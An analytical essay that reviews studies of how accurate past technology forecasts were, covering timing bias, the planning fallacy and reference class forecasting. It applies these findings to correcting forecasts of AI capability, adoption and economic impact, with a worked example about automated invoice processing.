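Nine of the fifteen forecasts overestimated the speed of adoption and four underestimated it, but these counts don't show how common each error is, because people remember spectacularly wrong forecasts and these fifteen are among the best remembered. A fairer test would use collections in which someone scored every forecast that could be checked, including the dull ones.

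### Mullins's 435 forecasts

Mullins's 2018 study is the largest such collection of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, including RAND's 1964 report, *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations projections and two NASA studies. One contained no original forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and 761 of these were specific enough to check. Mullins's team determined the outcomes of 435 but lacked the time or evidence to resolve the rest.

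Only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology. Another 135 were about population, 91 about the economy, and the rest about energy, natural resources and the environment. Overall, 152 (35%) came true on time, including 37% of those about technology, 41% of those about population and 18% of those about the economy.

The table gives the hit rate for each method, along with the average timing error of the events Mullins could date. A negative error means events came sooner than forecast.

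| Method | Forecasts checked | Came true on time | Events with a timing error | Average timing error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 7 | 100% | 7 | +0.9 |
| Extending trends in data | 80 | 48% | 52 | +0.6 |
| Judging trends without figures | 37 | 41% | 25 | -0.4 |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% | 63 | -1.4 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 64 | -0.8 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 19 | -6.3 |
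| Analysis of published sources | 8 | 13% | 6 | -0.5 |

Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. The difference is too large to be chance, but the methods may not be the cause. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from the RAND study and all the qualitative trend forecasts from one NASA report, so the comparison is partly between RAND's questions and NASA's. A 1983 report on American agriculture got the perfect score. One of its forecasts was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, which is much easier to get right than a date for fusion power.

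Forecasters looking ten years ahead did almost three times as well as luck, while those looking more than twenty years ahead did only slightly better than luck. Hit rates were 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, and Mullins concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the margin for error grows with how far ahead a forecast looks, and so does the chance of a lucky hit, from about 12% at ten years to 17% on average at 11 to 20 years and 31% at 21 to 36 years.

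### Did every method beat guessing?

Mullins also concludes that all seven methods predicted better than an uninformed guess, which would be right 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't show this, because it assumes that a method is at least as good as guessing and looks for evidence that it is worse. After Mullins dropped three outliers, 10 of the 58 expert forecasts (17%) were successes. A method with a true success rate of 21% would do that badly or worse about 30% of the time, so the test could not show that experts were worse than guessing, but that doesn't mean they were better.

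The test can also be reversed to check whether each method beats the 21% guess rate. Trend analysis, models and scenarios pass easily, but expert opinion fails. An appendix to the study makes the experts look even worse, with 9 successes in 61 and a 4% probability of doing that badly by guessing, but the correct probability at a 21% guess rate is about 15%.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that the comparison with guessing is unconvincing and that the results are difficult to learn from. Most old forecasts have no stated probability, and it is hard to know how difficult they were at the time.

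### Whether early and late errors balance

The most direct evidence on speed bias is Mullins's finding, based on the 236 events in the table, that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early and too late. The forecasts' average error, weighted by the number of events, is -1.0 years, so they were very slightly too cautious.

Mullins left out twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. Nine of the twelve events came earlier than forecast and only three came later, so leaving them out did not hide a tendency to overestimate speed. Five of the nine, including the RAND panel's rocket weapon for soldiers, had happened before anyone forecast them. With all twelve included, the average error is -1.8 years, so the omission made the forecasters look less cautious than they were.

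The missing events matter much more. Excluding the outliers leaves 423 forecasts, 187 of which have no recorded timing error. Some of the 187 predicted that a situation would continue, such as Asia still having most of the world's people in 2000. If such a forecast failed, Mullins did not look for a date. Others, including the 39 unrealised expert forecasts, predicted events that had not happened by 2018. Each of those 39 was at least 18 years overdue.

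Adding just those 39 events, with an error of 18 years each, moves the average error from -1.0 years to at least +1.7. Adding 13 would have been enough to make it positive. Early and late errors therefore balance only among events that happened.

Even among those events, the method limits early errors more than late ones. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000 could be up to 33 years too late without describing something that already existed, but Mullins could record it as at most 18 years too early because the scoring ended in 2018.

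The dates are also less precise than they look. Mullins's team rated 41% of the forecasts as needing moderate or heavy interpretation. Muehlhauser gives the example of RAND's forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

Other timing errors mean little. NASA forecast in 1975 that the American space programme would collect more data between then and 2000 than it had in 1974. Mullins's team took the midpoint of the range, 1987.5, as the forecast date, dated the event to 1988 and recorded an error of half a year. That small error is weak evidence of good timing, because almost any date would have fitted the forecast.

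Mullins does not report timing errors for technology separately, so the average includes forecasts of population and national income. A population forecast that was too slow because birth rates stayed high is not evidence of whether engineers overestimate their inventions. We therefore can't tell from the study whether technologists are biased about speed, but the forecast events that did happen were not usually late.

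### Smaller studies of technology forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reached the same conclusion about timing using only forecasts of technology. It adds less support than an independent study would, because Mullins was one of its four researchers and both studies measured timing in the same way.

The two studies differ on how well experts forecast. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's long-range collection, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had a dated outcome, compared with 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. One possible reason is that Fye's team left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while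 many of RAND's covered longer periods. Specialists may know which projects will succeed in the next few years but not what will come after them.

Longer-range forecasts also did worse within Fye's collection. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite that 14% as a reason to doubt long-range forecasting, but report a far better record for the military forecasts they examined.

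One study collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list, and Fye's team found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Information technology was therefore easier to predict in all three collections. Albright attributed this to computing's steadily rising capability and falling cost, while the other two studies left the reason open.

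The score of 0.76 is hard to compare with Mullins's 35%. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, a tested system existed anywhere in the world, was on sale or was in trial use. They therefore counted an event that came fifteen years early as a success, which Mullins would usually have counted as a failure. They also replaced cautious wording with flat assertions and dropped vague forecasts. Their list includes contradictory forecasts, such as one that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that no aircraft or vehicle would, so one of the two was bound to be roughly right.

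They left adoption out because armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons in quantity. Their result therefore supports the view that people who follow a technology can often tell what it will be able to do, but it is not evidence about how soon anyone will use it.

Commercial success is a much harder test. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published lists of ten emerging technologies that "will soon have a profound impact on the economy". In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up the sales, mostly as of 2015, of the 40 technologies the magazine chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005.

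| Annual sales | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 (data mining) |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 3 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 |
| Under $100 million | 14 |
| Too vague to measure | 7 |

The magazine also missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones, cloud computing, tablets and social networks. Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university researchers, who tend to pick research fields rather than products. Many successful products combined components that were rapidly becoming cheaper, such as memory chips and internet connections, and needed no recent scientific discovery. However, Funk picked the eight from the business press, knowing that they had succeeded.

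Some of the choices were early rather than wrong. Natural language processing, chosen in 2001, had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's count. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are language models, had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. If "soon" meant within five years, the magazine was nearly twenty years early by Funk's $10 billion standard. But it would also have been wrong to call natural language processing a failure in 2015.

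### The planning fallacy

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average but took about 55. People tend to imagine the steps of the current project and forget how often unexpected problems delayed earlier ones.

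GM's Cruise fits this explanation. It planned to open a driverless service in San Francisco in 2019 but didn't open it to the public until 2022. But the fallacy concerns work that forecasters do themselves, and adoption depends on what other people do. Donald Porter was forecasting demand in his own industry, as an employee of a phone company, yet his forecast for mobile phones was 12 years too slow. The fallacy also can't explain why Kahn and Wiener expected human hibernation, since they weren't trying to develop it.

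### Forecasters' incentives

Many forecasters have little to lose by being wrong. Muehlhauser found that most long-range studies had no definite plan to check their forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies had ever checked them. Few of the studies made forecasters compete on the same questions, and some used scoring methods that did not reward honest probabilities.

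Weak incentives explain careless forecasts, but errors lean toward early dates only when forecasters have a reason to prefer them. The Atomic Energy Commission had such a reason because its job included promoting the industry whose growth it was forecasting. The carmakers had one too, because they wanted to attract investors and engineers.

Funk argues that private companies probably forecast better than public bodies, because investors punish bad choices. The solar forecasts don't fit this. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie sold forecasts to clients who needed them to be right, yet their forecasts of solar installations were far too low. The carmakers also answered to investors, but when Brooks checked 18 forecasts by car and technology executives whose dates had passed, none had come true. Investors may punish a company much more for a bad product than for a missed date, and a company can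 use an exciting date to raise money long before anyone can check it.

### Conditions that must all hold

A technology may need several things to go right before people can use it. Suppose a driverless taxi service needs reliable software, affordable sensors, a permit, insurance and willing passengers. If each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2020, the chance that all five are ready is one in 32. For the service to have an even chance, each would need to be about 87% likely. A forecaster who expects the service to arrive when a typical condition is met will be much too early.

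If the conditions are linked, the error is smaller. A city that sees the software is reliable may quickly grant a permit, and insurers may follow. In the extreme case, where all five conditions depend on the same breakthrough, the chance remains one in two.

RAND's forecast that office automation would displace a quarter of the work force fits this explanation because it depended on several such steps. The explanation does not fit Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was thirty years too early even though a chess program needs no customers, permits or new habits, only better play.

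The same arithmetic can make forecasters too slow when an event could happen in any of several ways. Six Millennium Prize problems were open in 2024, and solving any one of them would have met the researchers' example of a long-standing problem. If AI had a 10% chance of solving each by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have a 47% chance of solving at least one. Someone who considered only how hard each problem was could easily give too late a date. This may partly explain why the researchers' median was 28 years too late, though AI also improved much faster than they expected.

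### Fame for bold forecasts

Some of technologists' apparent bias toward early dates may come from which forecasts people remember. Suppose 100 experts forecast a date, their average is exactly right, and their answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. The five earliest forecasts will then be about 20 years too early on average. If journalists quote only those five, the whole group will look far too optimistic.

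Predictions of human-level AI only partly fit this account. Simon famously forecast it within twenty years, but a minority of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll shared that view.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the poll, which included people who would never have made headlines. Most of its respondents still gave dates that were too early. Nor does it fully account for Kahn and Wiener's list, where the graders scored all 100 items, or the Atomic Energy Commission's official forecasts for 2000, which were all far too high.

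Forecasts can also become famous for being too cautious, as with McKinsey's supposed forecast of 900,000 mobile phone users and Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine. A collection of famous mistakes can therefore make forecasters look too hopeful or too cautious, depending on which ones the collector looks for.

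## Adjusting forecasts of AI deployment and impact

Forecasters can correct a new forecast by the typical error of similar past forecasts, a method project planners call reference class forecasting. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The planner picks a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, works out how far off their forecasts were, and uses that spread of errors to correct the new forecast.

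Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The record of past teams gave a better estimate of the completion date and also showed that the work might never be finished. A forecaster who only moves the date back leaves out that possibility.

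The first practical use of the method came in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had collected the cost overruns of 46 finished rail projects for Britain's Department for Transport. Half went over budget by more than about 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The tram's promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures instead. A budget of £357 million (255 × 1.40) would have a 50% chance of being enough, and £400 million (255 × 1.57) an 80% chance.

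Arup warned that both figures were probably too low because the plan was at an earlier stage than the projects in the reference class. Edinburgh opened a single line in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The comparison is rough because prices had risen and the route was partly different, but the correction was in the right direction and probably too small. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes a later project to enlarge the reference classes.

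Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate exaggeration by promoters who need a low estimate to win funding. Honest forecasters will welcome a correction, but promoters have no reason to correct their own estimates, so an outsider has to do it. The same is true of a company that forecasts an early date for AI deployment to attract investors.

### Why one discount for all AI forecasts fails

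One shortcut is to double the predicted wait in every AI forecast. If progress is linear, this halves the gain expected by a fixed date. The table applies this adjustment to the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Forecast with the gain halved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
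| Cybench | 62% | 48.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 42% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 21% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $10 billion | $30.4 billion |

The discount makes all six forecasts worse. Cutting the gains by only a quarter would have improved the SWE-bench forecast and worsened the other five. The six results are not independent, since faster progress in 2025 raised all of them, but other forecasts from the period also underestimated progress. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it reached that level in April.

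Halving the same survey's forecast of public concern, from 2% of Americans to 1%, would have brought it closer to the actual 0.6%. A discount that improves forecasts of how people will react can therefore make forecasts of test scores and sales less accurate.

### A correction for each stage

Recent capability forecasts need little or no shift if they come from the median of a large survey, but the boldest ones should be moved later. In a July 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so a year in the scenario took 16 months. Todd's estimate for company leaders implies multiplying their predicted waits by one to three. Forecasts for machines that have to work in the physical world need a larger correction, as the carmakers' dates did. In every case the range should be wider in both directions, because the errors since 2021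 come from one unusually fast period that may not last.

Replacing the forecast date with a growth rate from similar cases gives a better forecast of adoption. For AI itself, the share of American firms using it in any business function rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in the year to November 2026, according to the Census data that Kent Applied reproduces. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a growth rate k of about 0.5 a year. The rate is almost the same for the older survey question, about using AI to produce goods or services. Tabarrok puts the share of firms doing so at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, and Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, puts it at 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025.

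Those figures count a firm as an adopter as soon as it uses AI for anything. The share of working hours that generative AI assists comes closer to measuring the share of a task that AI handles. It has grown at about 0.3 a year, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for electric motors and office computers.

Firms' own plans are a good guide to their AI use over the next six months and need no correction. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June.

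Forecasts of AI's impact need the largest correction, in size as well as timing. Experiments often find that AI makes people 10 to 55% better at a task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that surveys and official records show much smaller effects, probably because firms need time to reorganise and invest. Light use also limits the gains. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI cut the time for that work by 30%, it would save about half an hour, or roughly 1% of a 40-hour week.

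American productivity surged around the time electric motors passed half of factory capacity, and again around the time half of workers used computers. A forecaster could therefore expect any surge from AI when serious use reaches about the halfway point, rather than when the first adopters start. But two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and British factories electrified without a comparable surge, so the forecast should also allow for a small effect or none.

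### A worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a software company forecasts that AI will handle half of American firms' supplier invoices by the end of 2029, checking each one against the order and approving the payment.

The forecaster first needs to date the capability, which requires a standard for when AI has achieved it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) counted a capability as achieved only when AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Suppose a product met that standard for processing invoices at the end of 2025.

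The next step is to estimate when 10% of firms will use the product. AI use reached 10% of firms about two to three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That range depends on which Census question one uses and on extending the newer question's curve back to 2024. Some of those firms were using older kinds of AI, so the true lag for new products may be longer. With a two-year lag, AI for invoices would reach 10% of firms at the end of 2027.

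On an S-curve with growth rate k, going from 10% to 50% takes ln 9 / k years, which is 3.7 years at k = 0.6 and 14.6 years at k = 0.15. The fast rate is slightly above the current spread of AI among firms, and the slow rate is slightly above that of motors and computers. A forecaster might give the task a 10% chance of exceeding the fast rate, a 90% chance of exceeding the slow one, and a 50% chance of exceeding 0.3, which is half the fast rate, twice the slow one, and close to the growth in assisted hours.

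| Growth rate a year | Years from 10% to 50% | Half of firms by | Chance by then | Chance if one such task in five never gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 2031 | 10% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 2035 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 14.6 | 2042 | 90% | 72% |

For half of firms to reach this point by the end of 2029, the growth rate would have to be about 1.1. If possible growth rates follow a lognormal distribution through the three rates in the table, the chance of that is about 1%. Even if 10% of firms were already using the product, the chance would be only about 5%. These percentages are judgements, but meeting the company's date would require a growth rate about twice that of any AI adoption the Census has recorded.

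The share of firms using AI also differs from the share of invoices it handles. In the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. If large firms lead in the same way in invoice processing, and invoices are spread across firms as workers are, then at the middle rate, firms with half of all invoices would be using AI about two and a half years before half of firms were. But firms may keep difficult invoices for people. If each firm using AI gave it only 60% of its invoices, AI would not handle half of the total until firms with 83% of all invoices used it, which adds more than five years. Together, these adjustments move the middle date from 2035 to about 2038.

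Facts about the task help a forecaster choose between the rates.

| Fact about the task | Case that suggests a fast rate | Case that suggests a slow rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Chatbots ran on phones people already owned | Driverless taxis need new cars |
| Liability | A worker checks an e-mail before sending it | American law requires a physician to interpret mammograms |
| Physical work | Software can summarise a document by itself | Someone has to collect a patient's specimen |
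| Reorganisation | A writing tool fits into an existing job | Owners had to rearrange factories around unit drive |
| Cost | Solar panels kept getting cheaper | Reactors became more expensive |

Invoice processing has some features from each column. Most firms already have accounting software that an AI product could plug into, and the work involves no physical objects. But to prevent fraud, firms often require two people to approve a payment, and managers would have to redesign those checks. The middle rate seems reasonable, though the fast one is more likely at small firms where the owner approves every payment.

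The effect on jobs needs a separate estimate. If a clerk spends 40% of the week on invoices, AI that handles half of them frees at most 20% of the week, minus the time spent checking its work. A firm with one clerk still needs that clerk, and a firm with ten might wait for two to leave rather than lay them off.

### How economists allow for slow adoption

Several economic models of AI include an adoption delay. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, extends a formula by the economist Daron Acemoglu that multiplies the share of the economy AI affects by the costs it saves there. Arnon estimated that AI could affect 40% of GDP and that firms would find 23% of that work worth automating, or just under 10% of GDP. Adopters would save about 25% of labour costs at first and 40% later. Arnon then multiplied the long-run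 gain by an adoption rate that rises over time.

Arnon's model estimates that AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2025 and 0.2 points at its peak in 2032. Arnon based the timeline on earlier workplace technologies, which 40 to 50% of workers were using by the end of the technologies' first decade. Generative AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years. This suggests that the timeline may be too slow, but it doesn't refute the model, because Arnon's adoption rate is for tasks rather than workers.

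*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) uses three adoption paths, a slow one based on electricity, a medium one based on computers and the internet, and a fast one based on mobile phones. It counts only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions. In the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, the share of such firms reaches 30% by 2034 on the slow path and about 60% on the fast one. From a starting point of 10%, the share of American firms that used AI in production in autumn 2025, these figures imply growth rates of about 0.15 and 0.3. Even the fast path therefore only matches the middle rate for invoices, and it is well below the current pace.

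Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker in the United States and Britain. Different assumptions about adoption explain only part of that range, because the higher estimates also assume more capable AI.

Acemoglu's own estimate, made in April 2024, was much lower, a rise of no more than about 0.55% over ten years in output relative to labour and capital combined. In October 2026 he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but maintained that adoption in production was still slow, according to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

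For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They separated AI's capability from its use by describing three levels of capability in 2030 and reminding respondents that rules, social norms and technical difficulties could delay its use. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050. Some economists noted that earlier technologies took several decades after they spread to affect productivity.

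In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change in 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, because at the middle rate a technology that reached 10% of firms in 2032 would reach 90% by about 2047. Economists who expect modest growth in 2050 must therefore be assuming either slower adoption or additional obstacles, such as an ageing population or energy shortages. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive, which is another reason to correct impact forecasts separately.

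### Objections to correcting

The AI Futures Project and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* both set out the most serious objection, that AI may speed up its own adoption, which would make past growth rates a poor guide. In the invoice example, a growth rate of 1.2 would take AI from 10% to 50% of firms by October 2029, just before the deadline. Someone who thinks growth that fast has a one in ten chance should raise the probability of the company's forecast from 1% to about 11%.

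That is a large change, but the forecast is still unlikely to come true. Even if an AI can connect itself to a firm's accounts, someone has to settle who pays for a fraudulent transfer. Forecasters can also check whether AI has begun to do the work of adoption. If it has, growth rates should jump first at software companies, where the obstacles are smallest.

Critics can also object that the reference classes are small and hand-picked. Flyvbjerg had 172 road projects, while a forecaster of AI adoption has a handful of technologies, nearly all of them successes. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. The choice of class greatly affects the middle date. With a middle rate of 0.2, half of firms would use AI for invoices by the end of 2038, and with 0.5 they would by the middle of 2032. But neither rate comes close to meeting the company's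 2029 deadline, so that date is too early either way. Forecasters can limit hand-picking by naming their class before they see the answer, and by giving more weight to AI's own growth rates as the data accumulate. A class of successes also tends to make adoption look too fast, so a fairer one would probably push the dates later.

People who plan for risks need early dates even if those dates are unlikely, and they can get them from a corrected forecast by choosing an earlier point in its range. Arup gave the Scottish Parliament one budget with an even chance of being enough and a larger one for people who could not afford to run out. A bank regulator worried about AI approving payments could prepare for it to happen by 2031, which has a 10% chance, while a college deciding how many bookkeepers to train might use 2035. If preparing costs £1 million and being caught unprepared would cost £50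 million, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

Some risks don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal who wants to forge invoices needs only one working system, however many firms use AI. For harms of this kind, planners should use the date the capability arrives, without correcting for adoption.
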